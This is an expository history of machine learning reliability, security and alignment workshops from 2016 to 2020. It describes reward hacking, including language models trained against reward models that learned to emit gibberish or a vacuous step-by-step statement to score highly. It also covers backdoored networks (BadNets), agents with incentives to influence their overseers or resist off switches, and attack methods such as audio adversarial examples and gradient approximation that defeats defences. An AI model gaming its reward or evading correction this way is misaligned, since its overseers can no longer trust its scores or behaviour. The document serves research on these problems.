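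Under human factors, the organizers asked what happens if the people using a system are "suboptimal or even adversarial". This question connects safety and security more closely than anything else in the three calls. Suppose a robot learns its goals by watching people, and one of them behaves badly to mislead it. A security researcher would call this data poisoning, and a safety researcher would call it a failure of value alignment.

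### What researchers presented

Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Percy Liang*, summarised the New York discussions for the website of the Future of Life Institute, which had awarded Liang a grant. One topic was how to estimate causal effects, for example from medical records instead of a controlled trial. Another was how to train classifiers that withstand attacks on their training or test data. Two more topics concerned agents that learn by trial and error. One was how to make them avoid large risks when their model of the world may be wrong, and the other was how to guarantee that they obey rules about the order of events, such as never entering a junction before the light is green.

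Participants also recommended using a red team, a group that attacks its own side's system, to alter or poison the data. Red teams are a long-standing security practice, so participants were already borrowing at least one method from that field. Liang thought that a research community was "coalescing nicely" and that the work was excellent, though he was a grant holder judging a workshop he had helped to run.

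The Barcelona programme is better documented. The workshop book from NIPS (2016) lists seven half-hour invited talks, five 15-minute talks on submitted papers, three rounds of short poster presentations and a closing panel on the challenges of making machine learning reliable in practice. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge counted 29 papers. The book gives titles for the five that had talks, and Viktoriya Krakovna of the Future of Life Institute described three more shortly after the workshop. The table sorts these eight papers and the invited talks by subject.

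| Subject | Invited talks | Papers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks | Doug Tygar (no title given); Ian Goodfellow on adversarial examples; Yishay Mansour on corrupted observations | *Summoning Demons*, on exploitable bugs in machine learning |
| Shift and causal inference | Jennifer Hill on methods for causal inference | *Robust Covariate Shift Classification Using Multiple Feature Views* |
| Objectives and rewards | Anca Dragan on learning reliable objectives | *Towards Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning*; *Should Robots Have Off Switches?* |
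| Engineering practice | Martin Zinkevich on rules for reliable machine learning; Mykel Kochenderfer on avoiding aircraft collisions | *What's your ML Test Score?*; *TensorFlow Debugger* |
| Between subjects | – | *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*; *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* |

Attacks had the largest share of the invited talks. Tygar's place in that row is inferred from his earlier work, including the 2006 paper with Barreno and colleagues that classified attacks on learning systems. The papers are a less balanced sample, because Krakovna chose her three for their relevance to long-term safety and the other 21 could have been about any topic in the call.

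Mansour's talk shows how a result about attackers can also apply to accidents. He described a game between a predictor h and an adversary who alters each input using one of a fixed list of rules, ρ₁ to ρₘ. If the adversary has to choose a rule in advance, the predictor tries to minimise

maxᵢ E[ ℓ(h(ρᵢ(x)), y) ],

where E is the average over inputs and ℓ is the loss. If the adversary sees each input before choosing, the predictor tries to minimise

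E[ maxᵢ ℓ(h(ρᵢ(x)), y) ].

The second quantity is never smaller than the first, because the adversary can pick the worst rule for each input separately. Mansour and his collaborators found efficient, near-optimal strategies for both versions. They also showed that a predictor trained on clean examples but tested on altered ones does nearly as well as possible when it uses the hypothesis with the fewest errors on altered inputs.

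These formulas do not require a person to choose the rule. One rule might put a sticker on a stop sign and another might cover its lower half with snow, and a predictor prepared for the worst rule on the list is prepared for both. However, someone has to write the list first, and the result gives no protection against attacks or kinds of weather left off it.

The two papers that fall between security and safety involve neither an attacker nor an ordinary accident. In "Online Prediction with Selfish Experts", the system relies on forecasters who may mislead it for their own benefit without wanting it to fail.

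The intrinsic fear paper, by Zachary Lipton and colleagues, concerns an agent that learns by trial and error and forgets its worst mistakes. Once it has learned to avoid crashing, for example, crashes become rare in its recent experience, a distribution shift caused by the agent's own improvement. It then gradually forgets to avoid them and crashes again. Lipton and colleagues added a second model that estimates how likely each situation is to lead to a catastrophe within a set number of steps, so that the agent stays away from dangerous situations.

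### The sponsors and their reasons

Most of the known sponsors were organisations concerned with extreme risks from technology. The Future of Life Institute wrote in its *2016 Annual Report* (2017) that it had co-organised and sponsored the New York meeting, which it called an "AI safety" workshop. It probably contributed more to the organisers' research. According to Kumar, the institute recommended $255,160 for Liang's project on detecting failures. Kumar's *AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich* (2016) lists $200,000 for Dietterich's project on detecting anomalies, and Kumar's *AI Researcher Adrian Weller* (2016) lists $50,000 for Weller's project on AI agents that police themselves.

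For the Barcelona workshop, Steinhardt thanked the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, together with CSER and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which is also based at Cambridge. CSER wrote that it supported such workshops because they "embed safety in the wider field" and give researchers somewhere to publish, and that this one had encouraged leading AI researchers to publish on AI safety. It described all 29 papers as work "in AI safety", a very broad use of the term, since one of them presented a debugger for Google's TensorFlow software.

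Open Philanthropy's reasons for supporting the Barcelona workshop are less clear, but a later grant may help explain them. Open Philanthropy recommended $6,771 for the NIPS workshop Machine Learning and Computer Security and classified the grant under potential risks from advanced AI, so its staff evidently saw security research as relevant to those risks. The Sydney call lists no sponsor.

### How openly the call discussed long-term problems

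Krakovna (2016) wrote in *AI Safety Highlights from NIPS 2016* that two other events at the conference had dealt with near-term safety, while the reliability workshop "also covered long-term problems". Three of the six NIPS papers she recommended on long-term safety came from the workshop. Jan Leike and Lipton, who each co-authored one of those three, gave her comments on the article.

One paper, by Stuart Armstrong and Leike, is about inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers what people want from how they behave. An agent that earns reward while it is still learning what counts as reward may have an incentive to interfere with the learning, for instance by steering people towards expressing wishes that are easy to satisfy. In the off-switch paper, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and Stuart Russell examine the drawbacks of giving an agent incentives to comply. Both papers are about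 agents that can influence the people in charge of them, and Krakovna's description of these questions as long-term seems fair.

A researcher who read only the call would have had little reason to expect a long-term theme. Existential risk appears only in the name of a sponsor, CSER, and the call does not mention superhuman machines or the distant future. The parts closest to the theme are the topic of value learning and a question about running autonomous systems at a scale where people can no longer monitor them. The organisers had been slightly more explicit in New York, where they wanted AI to be "robust and beneficial in the long run", but they left that phrase out of the later calls.

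NIPS attendees would have seen even less about long-term safety in the conference's own abstracts than in the full calls. In 2016, NeurIPS's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* lists four of the call's five aspects of reliability, omitting value learning. The 2017 abstract omits value alignment and reward hacking, which are both in the full call. The abstracts are short, so space may be the only reason. Either way, the long-term papers were presented under a description that a researcher with no interest in the long term could accept.

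### The breadth of "reliable"

Dietterich, Critch and Taylor, all organisers, could want guarantees about how a system would handle unfamiliar inputs without agreeing on which danger mattered most. Oregon State University reported Dietterich's view that the most realistic risks from AI were basic mistakes, breakdowns and cyber attacks, more than machines that run amok and try to destroy humanity. Critch and Taylor worked at an institute devoted to machines far more capable than people. The theme also appealed to people well outside both safety and security. Sébastien Destercke, a French computer scientist, forwarded the 2017 call to a mailing list on imprecise probability and particularly recommended the part on robustness.

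This breadth left open how researchers should judge a result. None of the calls mentions a threat model, so authors could measure reliability either on average or against an attacker, and those from the two traditions were likely to choose differently. Under awareness, for example, the organisers asked whether a system could identify "strange" inputs. Some of the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner broke in 2017 might have worked reasonably well on inputs that nobody had designed to fool them, but they worked poorly against an attacker who knew about the detector.

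The organisers also covered only part of security. They asked about attackers who feed a system bad data but did not mention those who try to extract private data from it, although privacy was a large part of AISec. ICML's *Workshop Program* (2017) lists a separate workshop on differential privacy and cryptography, Private and Secure Machine Learning. It met in another room on the same day, so anyone interested in both kinds of attack had to divide their time.

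## Two workshops at NIPS 2017: computer security and aligned artificial intelligence

Jacob Steinhardt, who had helped run all three meetings of Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild, helped organise two separate workshops at NIPS in December 2017, one on computer security and the other on alignment. The earlier workshop had included both subjects in a single call for papers. The 2017 workshops met on consecutive days in Long Beach, California, so the same person could attend both.

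The security workshop took place on Friday 8 December, according to NeurIPS's *Machine Learning and Computer Security*. Steinhardt organised it with Nicolas Papernot, Bo Li, Chang Liu, Percy Liang and Dawn Song. The alignment workshop followed on Saturday. NIPS's *Aligned Artificial Intelligence* lists its organisers as Steinhardt, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, David Duvenaud, David Krueger and Anca Dragan. Only Steinhardt organised both. Liang, Hadfield-Menell and Duvenaud had also worked on the earlier workshop, but Liang joined the security team and the other two joined the alignment team.

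According to *NIPS 2017 Notes* (Abel, 2017), NIPS registrations rose from 5,000 in 2016 to 8,000 in 2017, and the conference had a new set of competitions, including one on adversarial attacks and defences.

Friday's workshop had seven invited talks, including Alan Qi on security work at the payments company Ant Financial, Clark Barrett on the formal verification of neural networks, and Kamalika Chaudhuri on protecting privacy when people's data are correlated. Saturday's workshop had six half-hour talks. Satinder Singh spoke about how an agent can ask questions to avoid side effects, Gillian Hadfield about incomplete contracts as a model for alignment, and Paul Christiano about learning from human feedback. Owain Evans, Jan Leike and Ian Goodfellow gave the others. Goodfellow, a researcher at Google Brain known for early work on adversarial examples, was the only invited speaker at both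 workshops.

### What the two calls covered

The security organisers wanted machine learning to have the well-defined attack models and proofs that traditional computer security has. They considered this difficult because attackers can target a learning system in many ways, the origins of its data are hard to trace, and researchers lacked formal definitions of security that suit such systems.

The full call for the NeurIPS security workshop listed nine topics. Several would have been familiar at AISec, such as spam detection, data poisoning and adversarial examples. Others were more theoretical, including formal verification and white papers on threat models. The organisers asked authors to explain clearly how their work related to security, for instance by describing an attack model and how the work addressed it. The calls for Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild included no such request.

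The list of topics included "strategic analysis of present or future security / misuse risks". Misuse, which "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had called abuse, does not require anyone to attack a learning system. Allan Dafoe gave an invited talk on international security and AI in the session on machine learning, cybersecurity and society, which Steinhardt chaired. This interest in future risks may help explain Open Philanthropy's grant to the workshop.

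The alignment organisers started from incentives. People often have incentives that conflict with those of their employers or clients, and the organisers expected artificial agents to have similar problems. They asked for work on three challenges:

- **Learning what people want**, for example by asking them, watching them or collecting their feedback.
- **Building reliable systems** that can handle distribution shift, misspecified models or adversarial data. The suggested methods included adversarial training, which means training a model on adversarial examples, and "KWIK" learning, in which a system must either answer accurately or admit that it does not know.
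- **Coping with limited rationality and information**, as when users make mistakes or describe a task incompletely.

Attackers therefore appear in only one of the alignment call's three challenges, as a possible source of bad data. The organisers also welcomed any other work on value alignment and did not ask authors to describe a threat or a model of how the system might fail.

The security workshop had an "encore" track for papers that had already appeared elsewhere, so a researcher could publish at AISec in the autumn and present the same paper to a machine learning audience in December. Steinhardt and Chang Liu chaired the 13-member programme committee, which included Nicholas Carlini, whose paper on breaking ten detectors had just appeared at AISec.

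### Which papers could have gone to either workshop

The security workshop gave its best attack paper award to *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which considers a customer who pays someone else to train a neural network. A malicious trainer can return a network that performs very well on the customer's own test data but contains a backdoor. The alignment organisers were mainly interested in systems that go wrong when everyone building them is honest, although one could also call a backdoored network misaligned, since it does not pursue its user's objective.

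*Impossibility and Uncertainty theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) presents work first shown as a poster at NIPS 2017. Its subtitle is "why your AGI should not have a utility function", where AGI means artificial general intelligence and a utility function is a formula that ranks every outcome. This problem involves no attacker, so the work would have been very hard to submit to the security workshop.

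Wang, Wang and colleagues' *Safer Classification by Synthesis* (2017) suited both workshops. They trained a separate image generator for each class. To classify a new picture, their system finds the closest imitation each generator can produce and picks the class with the best match. They presented the method as a response to worries about adversarial examples, but the main benefit they reported was on inputs unlike the training data, where ordinary networks give wrong labels with high confidence. They spoke at the alignment workshop. At the security workshop, reviewers such as Carlini would probably have wanted to know how well the method worked against an attacker who knew about it.

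The table applies both calls to these three papers and four other presentations, which it judges by their titles.

| Work | Where presented | Security call | Alignment call |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Practical Machine Learning for Cloud Intrusion Detection" | Security | Fits | Does not fit |
| *BadNets*, by Gu and colleagues | Security | Fits | Fits loosely |
| "Provable defenses against adversarial examples" | Security | Fits | Fits, under reliability |
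| *Safer Classification by Synthesis*, by Wang and colleagues | Alignment | Fits, if it includes an attack model | Fits, under reliability |
| "Robust Covariate Shift with Exact Loss Functions" | Alignment | Does not fit without an attacker | Fits, under reliability |
| "Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects" | Alignment | Does not fit | Fits, under human preferences |
| The impossibility theorems, by Eckersley | Alignment | Does not fit | Fits |

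The papers that could have gone to either workshop were about how a model handles strange or hostile inputs. Papers on using machine learning to detect intruders fitted only the security workshop, and papers on working out what people want only the alignment workshop. Distribution shift without an attacker, which had been central to Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild, now fitted only the alignment workshop's call for papers.

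### Goodfellow's argument

At the alignment workshop, Goodfellow (2017), in *Adversarial Robustness for Aligned AI*, argued that the overlap between the two subjects was more than a matter of shared methods. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To align a system is to make it learn and respect human preferences.
2. Engineers often do this by training a model on people's judgements and using the model's score as the reward.
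3. A system that maximises this reward searches for whatever the reward model scores highly.
4. An attacker also searches for inputs that a model scores highly when it should not. The reward model therefore faces the same kind of search in both cases.
5. Current models fail often under attack, and are more confident when they are wrong.
6. So anyone who wants to use alignment to guarantee safety probably has to solve adversarial robustness first.

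In the first step, Goodfellow defined alignment very broadly. The definition included object recognition, because an image classifier learns people's preferences about how to categorise pictures. Under this definition, an attacker who wants a classifier to label an image as an aeroplane looks for an input that raises the model's estimate that people would call it one, which is much the same as what a reward maximiser does. Goodfellow could therefore apply years of results on image classifiers directly to alignment. The definition leaves out the harder question of whose preferences a system should follow, which Goodfellow returned to elsewhere in the talk.

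The argument depends most on the fourth step. Goodfellow said that maximising a reward puts a system's components under "exactly the same situation as adversarial attack". But an attacker wants the model to be wrong, while a maximiser only optimises for a high score, which it can also get when the model is right. A small example shows when this difference matters.

### A reward maximiser with a bucket of soap

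Suppose a cleaning robot can use between 0 and 10 cups of soap. The owner's true satisfaction with x cups is V(x) = 8x − x². More soap makes the floor cleaner, but too much leaves it slippery. Satisfaction is highest at 4 cups, where V = 16.

The robot does not have access to V, only to two ratings from the owner: 7 points for 1 cup and 15 points for 3 cups. Its reward model is the straight line through them, R(x) = 4x + 3.

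| Cups of soap | True satisfaction V | Reward model's score R | Error R − V |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| 2 | 12 | 11 | −1 |
| 3 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| 4 | 16 | 19 | 3 |
| 7 | 7 | 31 | 24 |
| 10 | −20 | 43 | 63 |

An engineer who tested the model on amounts between 1 and 3 cups would find it accurate to within a point. But the robot picks the amount with the highest predicted score, which is 10 cups. The model predicts 43 points for that amount and the actual score is −20, the largest error for any amount the robot could have chosen. If the robot had picked a whole number of cups at random, the average error would have been 18 points.

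An attacker who wanted to make the model as wrong as possible would also have chosen 10 cups. The two searches agree because the score is R(x) = V(x) + e(x), where V(x) is real satisfaction and e(x) is the error, so the robot gains as much from a point of error as from a point of real satisfaction. Past 4 cups, the error grows faster than real satisfaction falls, so the robot keeps adding soap.

The same formula shows what kind of accuracy would make the robot safe. Suppose the error is never larger than δ in either direction, for any amount the robot can choose. Let a be the amount it picks and b the best amount. Then

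V(a) ≥ R(a) − δ ≥ R(b) − δ ≥ V(b) − 2δ,

so the robot loses at most 2δ compared with the best choice. This is a worst-case limit on the error, which is what security researchers demand of a defence. If the owner limits the robot to 4 cups, δ is only 3, and the robot happens to pick the best amount.

A reward model can also be badly wrong without doing any harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a model that adds the same constant to every score. The ranking of the options stays the same, so a maximiser still picks the best one. If the soap model overrated every amount by 50 points, the robot would use 4 cups. Adversarial robustness is therefore enough to make a learned reward safe to maximise, but not necessary. Safety depends on whether the model overrates the particular things that maximising it leads to.

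### Possible ways around the problem

Goodfellow considered two ways to avoid the problem without a robust reward model. One is to make the agent act cautiously when its confidence is low. Many alignment proposals depend on an agent having low confidence when it should, including work by Hadfield-Menell, an organiser of the workshop, that Goodfellow cited. But a network often has much higher confidence in an adversarial example than in an ordinary input that it classifies correctly. A car designed to slow down when it has low confidence about a snowy stop sign would not slow down if a sticker gave it high confidence in the wrong classification.

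The other is to copy things people have liked before instead of searching for the highest score. The soap robot would then use 3 cups and earn 15 points, one short of the maximum. Goodfellow thought imitation was easier than maximising but still unreliable, and gave examples from image generators. One had learned from its training pictures that cats are furry animals "accompanied by floating symbols", presumably the captions people add to cat pictures online.

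A third possibility is to keep asking people. The owner could rate the floor after the robot used 10 cups, and engineers could retrain the model. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), repeated retraining slows the damage but brings smaller gains each time. In the soap example, if the model can fit a curve, the third rating is enough to recover V exactly, and the robot will use 4 cups. If the model can fit only a straight line, the best fit to all three ratings slopes downwards, so the robot will use no soap. The model would predict about 17 points for this, but the robot would get 0.

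Retraining also comes after the first bad result. A slippery floor is a tolerable mistake to learn from, and retraining may be good enough for most products. It does not give the guarantee that Goodfellow was talking about, because the first mistake could be irreversible.

### The limits Goodfellow set

Goodfellow deliberately put an "if" in the main claim, and doubted that alignment was the only or best way to make systems safe. People have different values, and some have bad ones. Learning values also means modelling a black box, whereas a principle such as keeping an agent's effects small or reversible can be stated directly. The 4-cup limit in the soap example is such a rule. Goodfellow added that people live and work together without fully sharing each other's aims.

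Goodfellow also warned in the talk that the attacks most researchers in Goodfellow's own area studied, which make only a small change to each pixel, were "not the real problem". For alignment, Goodfellow said, researchers should define the problem by the inputs that a reward maximiser will visit. The soap robot went from 3 cups to 10, well outside anything the owner had rated, rather than making a tiny, invisible change to a familiar amount.

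Goodfellow also wanted a theory of how much robustness is possible, and cited a paper in which Gilmer and colleagues argue that sufficiently accurate models may not be feasible. If they are right, nobody can meet the condition in the sixth step of the argument, and alignment could never guarantee safety in this way.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR AI, develops the argument further. It subjectively rates how able and motivated a main system would be to exploit the "helper" models, such as reward models, that engineers use to align it. All the alignment approaches have some risk in this analysis, and many have a high risk. FAR AI was less worried about attacks on a main system that is already aligned, especially if that system could find and repair its own weaknesses.

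### What happened to thermometer encoding

Goodfellow presented the same two defences at both workshops: ensemble adversarial training and a new method called thermometer encoding. On Friday, *Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, 2017) presented them to the security audience without the argument about alignment. Ensemble adversarial training trains a model on adversarial examples made for several other models. All of the top ten entries in one development round of the conference's competition had used it in some form.

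Thermometer encoding addresses the nearly linear way neural networks respond to their inputs, which Goodfellow blamed for many adversarial examples. In a linear model with weights w, changing each pixel xᵢ by a small amount ε, matching the sign of its weight, raises the output by ε · Σ|wᵢ|. Because a picture has thousands of pixels, the total can be large enough to change the label.

The defence breaks up this smooth response by replacing each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros, like the marks on a thermometer. With ten levels, a brightness of 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. A small change in brightness now either leaves the row unchanged or flips a whole digit.

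The steps also hinder attackers. The usual attacks follow the gradient, which shows how the model's loss changes as each pixel changes, and a step function has no useful gradient. *Thermometer Encoding* therefore introduces attacks designed for this defence, and uses the strongest both to train the network and to test it. It reports 79.16% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, up from 50.00% for the best earlier defence. Buckman, Roy and colleagues submitted the paper to the security workshop, also presented it at a third NIPS workshop, Machine Deception, and then published it at ICLR in 2018.

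On a slide at the security workshop, Goodfellow admitted that the defence brought "only small improvement" against adversarial examples made for a different model and then transferred. This was already a sign of trouble, because an attacker who cannot see inside the model should do worse than one who can. If the outsider does better, the test with full access was probably too weak. Goodfellow left the caveat about transferred examples out of his slides for the alignment workshop the next day.

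Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found this problem. Transferred examples had cut the model's accuracy to 67%, while the designers' own attack, which had full access to the model, had cut it only to 80%. Athalye had demonstrated a different attack at the security workshop about an hour after Goodfellow's talk.

Athalye and his co-authors got past the steps by replacing them with a smooth ramp when calculating the gradient. They still ran each picture through the real encoding to see what the network did. The gradient was only approximate, but following it for enough rounds produced adversarial examples.

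| CIFAR-10 model, pixel changes up to 0.031 | Accuracy under the designers' attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thermometer encoding alone | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |

Adversarial training without thermometer encoding kept about 50% accuracy in the same study, so adding the encoding had made the network easier to fool. Athalye and colleagues explained that the network was trained only against the designers' comparatively weak attack and failed against a stronger one. They examined nine ICLR 2018 defences, including thermometer encoding. Seven relied on hiding useful gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly. Athalye and colleagues left out ensemble adversarial training because its designers had claimed only that it protects against attackers who cannot see inside the model.

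The failure supports Goodfellow's claim that machine learning was not ready to guarantee safety, and it removes one of the two remedies in the talk. All of these tests allowed only a small change to each pixel, so the defence failed on the easier version of the problem, which Goodfellow had said was not the real issue for alignment.

### Do systems still exploit learned rewards?

Engineers now routinely train language models on learned rewards, so researchers can test the third and fourth steps of Goodfellow's argument directly. The errors that training exposes can be mundane. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

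*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports on a language model that was rewarded for meeting the criteria in a grading rubric. The researchers also tracked a better measure of quality that was not used in training. On medical questions, both scores rose until about step 240, when the better measure peaked at 31.2%. It then declined while the rubric score kept climbing to 72%. On science questions, the better measure fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. Although the reward came from rubrics, the paper describes the same pattern as earlier work by Gao and colleagues on learned reward models. The first 240 steps also matter for Goodfellow's argument, because maximising the imperfect reward improved the answers during that time.

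Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) report a more extreme result in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*. They trained a language model to produce text that would score highly on a reward model that ranked first on a public benchmark. The language model produced gibberish that the reward model scored well above meaningful answers written by GPT-5. Random gibberish scored very low, so the training had exploited specific errors in the reward model, not a general tendency to overrate unfamiliar text. This was a deliberate attack, though, and the researchers removed restrictions that would normally keep a model's answers close to ordinary language.

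Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of the comparison between attackers and maximisers in *Reward Under Attack*. They studied process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. They first attacked three such models by adding up to 100 carefully chosen tokens (pieces of text) to flawed solutions of competition mathematics problems. The average score the smallest model gave rose from 0.24 to 0.95, while the average from a larger model in the same family rose only from 0.29 to 0.35. The score from the third model, which belongs to the Qwen family, fell.

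Tiwari and colleagues then used two of the reward models, the smallest and the Qwen one, to train a small language model without any deliberate attack. With the smallest, the reward rose above 0.8 while accuracy never passed 4%. With the Qwen model, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The language model had learned to output only a statement that it would solve the problem step by step, which scored well because the reward model checked for mistakes and the statement contained none.

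These were hard problems for a small language model, so low accuracy alone would mean little. More importantly, the reward rose almost to its limit without the answers getting better. For the smallest reward model, the researchers also reworded the trained model's solutions without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the average score from 0.25 to 0.64, and the rewording lowered it to 0.47, so about 43% of the gain had come from style.

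The Qwen result means that Goodfellow was wrong to call the two situations exactly the same. The attacker could only add text to an existing solution, while the language model in training could replace the whole answer, and it found an error that the attack had missed. A reward model can therefore pass a security test and still fail when a system maximises its score. This makes it more important to follow Goodfellow's advice to study the inputs that reward maximisers will visit.

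Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, had already tried something close to that advice. They trained a language model to find poor, unusual answers that a reward model overrated, then added those answers to the reward model's training data. Later training with the improved reward model was more stable and gave better results. But the method can correct only the errors that the language model finds, so it does not provide the worst-case limit that a safety guarantee would need.

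## The IEEE Deep Learning and Security Workshop, 2018 to 2022

In May 2018, five months after the two NIPS workshops, security researchers started their own workshop on deep learning alongside the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in San Francisco. About 153 people attended, nearly half the total for the symposium's six workshops and almost three times as many as the next largest, according to *IEEE Computer Society Symposium on Security and Privacy Workshops Report 2018* (Ciocarlie, 2018).

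The founders of the Deep Learning and Security Workshop mainly wanted to know what neural networks could do for security, whereas AISec's organisers had been inviting papers on attacks against learning systems for years.

### The first call and the first programme

The organisers of IEEE's *1st Deep Learning and Security Workshop* (2018) addressed their call to researchers interested in "the application of deep learning methods to computer security problems". They pointed to recent progress on images, audio and language, and asked whether the same methods could improve the detection of malware, phishing pages and software exploits. The workshop chair, Nikolaos Vasiloglou, worked at the antivirus company Symantec.

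This plan gave very little space to attacks on neural networks. The organisers listed 21 topics, and the last was "learning in adversarial environments". One of their seven research questions also concerned such environments, but it was about whether deep learning might cope with them better than older methods. Carlini and Wagner had already given good reason to doubt this when they broke ten detectors at AISec the previous autumn.

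The first programme had 21 papers, of which 19 are in the proceedings (IEEE, 2018) and two were extended abstracts. Judging by their titles, 13 of the 21 applied learning to a security task, such as spotting fake reviews or detecting attacks launched from household devices. The other eight, more than a third of the programme, were about attacking or protecting learning systems, which was a single topic at the bottom of the list. One of the eight, "Rogue Signs", was about deceiving traffic sign recognition with malicious adverts and logos, much like the stickers on the stop sign.

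The keynotes focused even more on attacks. Dawn Song spoke about AI and security in general, but the other two speakers chose adversarial examples. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, reviewed the state of defences and recommended directions for research. Goodfellow was on the workshop's steering committee, and also gave *The case for dynamic defenses against adversarial examples* (2019) at an ICLR safety workshop. Evans (2018), from the University of Virginia, described adversarial examples as a version of a problem that had been central to information security for thousands of years, and questioned how the term was usually defined.

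The call for papers was probably out of date by the time the workshop met. The organizers had written it in 2017, and the reviewers they recruited included Battista Biggio, Nicolas Papernot and Bo Li, who all worked on attacks. The best paper award went to a paper that was not about using deep learning as a security tool.

### Audio adversarial examples

That paper, *Audio Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2018), also opens the proceedings. Carlini and Wagner added a quiet noise to a recording of someone speaking, which made a speech recognition system transcribe it as any phrase they chose. Earlier researchers had to synthesise new audio to make sounds that a recogniser took for commands. The best existing attack on ordinary recordings, Houdini, could produce only phrases that sounded similar to the original, and its designers had suggested that speech was much harder to attack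 than images.

The target was Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech, a neural network that turns speech into text. It divides each second of sound into 50 frames and, for each frame, gives a probability to every letter, a space and a blank symbol, ε. To turn a sequence of symbols into text, the system merges repeated symbols and then deletes the blanks, so the seven frames "s s t ε o p p" become "stop".

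Many other sequences also become "stop", which makes the attack harder than it is for images. An image classifier gives one score for each label, so an attacker can raise the score of the desired label directly. Here the probability of a target phrase t is a sum over every sequence π that reduces to it:

Pr(t) = Σ_π Πᵢ yᵢ(πᵢ),

where yᵢ(πᵢ) is the probability of symbol πᵢ at frame i. DeepSpeech's designers trained it with the loss ℓ = −log Pr(t), which a computer can calculate efficiently without listing the sequences. Carlini and Wagner used the same loss for their attack. Given a recording x, they looked for an added noise d by solving

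minimise ‖d‖² + c · ℓ(x + d, t), with dB(d) − dB(x) ≤ τ.

The decibel level dB is 20 · log₁₀ of the largest value in the recording, so the constraint limits how loud the noise can be relative to the original. They lowered the limit τ each time the attack succeeded and stopped when they could find no quieter solution. They calculated gradients through the whole system, including the step that converts raw sound into frames, which earlier researchers had found difficult.

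Carlini and Wagner tested the attack on 100 recordings from Mozilla's Common Voice collection, with ten randomly chosen wrong phrases as targets for each. Every attack succeeded, meaning that the transcription matched the target exactly. One attack took about an hour on a single graphics card, or a few minutes each when they ran ten together.

The altered audio was "over 99.9% similar" to the original, according to the abstract, but the decibel figures are easier to interpret. The last column below converts them to the noise's peak as a share of the original sound's peak.

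| Attack | Average distortion | Noise peak compared with original |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speech into a chosen phrase | −31 dB | 2.8% |
| The same, with an improved loss | −38 dB | 1.3% |
| Speech into text at 50 characters per second | −18 dB | 13% |
| Classical music into a chosen phrase | −20 dB | 10% |
| Speech into silence | below −45 dB | under 0.6% |

Carlini and Wagner compared 31 decibels to the difference between a quiet room's background noise and a person talking. But the 95% interval for the basic attack ran from −45 to −15 dB. At −15 dB, the noise's peak amplitude is about 18% of the original's, which a listener would probably notice.

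If the target is "ABCD" and the system already outputs "ABCX", the ordinary loss still rewards making the A more like an A, although only the X needs to change. The improved loss avoids this wasted effort because it stops rewarding a letter once it scores higher than the alternatives. However, the quieter examples worked reliably only when DeepSpeech picked the most likely symbol at each frame. They often failed to produce the exact phrase when the system compared several possible sequences, as speech recognisers commonly do.

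Turning speech into silence was the easiest attack. Longer recordings were easier than short ones to turn into a given phrase, perhaps because the attacker could easily silence the unwanted sounds and keep the useful ones.

### Whether the attack worked through the air

The altered recordings stopped working when someone played them through a speaker and recorded them with a microphone, so Carlini and Wagner considered them a limited threat in practice. An attacker also needed complete knowledge of the model. The attack was realistic against a known transcription system that received the sound file directly, but not against a voice assistant across the room.

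They expected others to remove this limit, as researchers had already done for images, and took some steps themselves. Random noise too weak to change the transcription of normal speech was enough to undo the basic attack. They could make the attack withstand random noise at −30 dB, but this made the added sound about 10 dB louder. Making it survive MP3 compression added about 15 dB. For this, they calculated gradients as if compression left the sound unchanged, much as Athalye and colleagues approximated gradients for thermometer encoding.

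The audio results also gave some evidence against Goodfellow's explanation that adversarial examples arise because networks respond almost linearly to their inputs. If the response were close to linear, one step along the gradient should be enough. For audio, a single step could make the transcription wrong but could not produce a chosen phrase. The loss fell at first and then levelled off, while the slower search continued until it succeeded. Carlini and Wagner called this preliminary evidence, which seems right for an experiment on one system. They also noted that researchers had tested existing defences only on images, so nobody knew whether those defences would work for audio.

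### Equal billing from 2019

The organisers rewrote the call for the second meeting, IEEE's *2nd Deep Learning and Security Workshop* (2019). They wanted to bring together two "complementary views": deep learning as a tool for security, and the security of deep learning itself. They named adversarial perturbations, backdoors and membership inference as new kinds of attack, and added "attacks against deep learning" and "resilient and explainable deep learning" to the topics. Papers were due in December 2018, so the change came within about seven months of the first workshop.

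They kept this division in the 2020 call and later ones. The call in IEEE's *3rd Deep Learning and Security Workshop* (2020) no longer names particular attacks and says more generally that recent work had cast doubt on the robustness of neural networks. The leadership had changed more than the wording did. Vasiloglou was still workshop chair, but IEEE's submission page lists Biggio as programme committee chair and Carlini as co-chair.

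The table sorts the first three programmes by subject. The 2018 figures are based on titles and the later ones on the organisers' session headings.

| Year | Deep learning as a tool for security | Security of deep learning | Privacy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | 13 | 8 | – |
| 2019 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 2020 | 3 | 8 | – |

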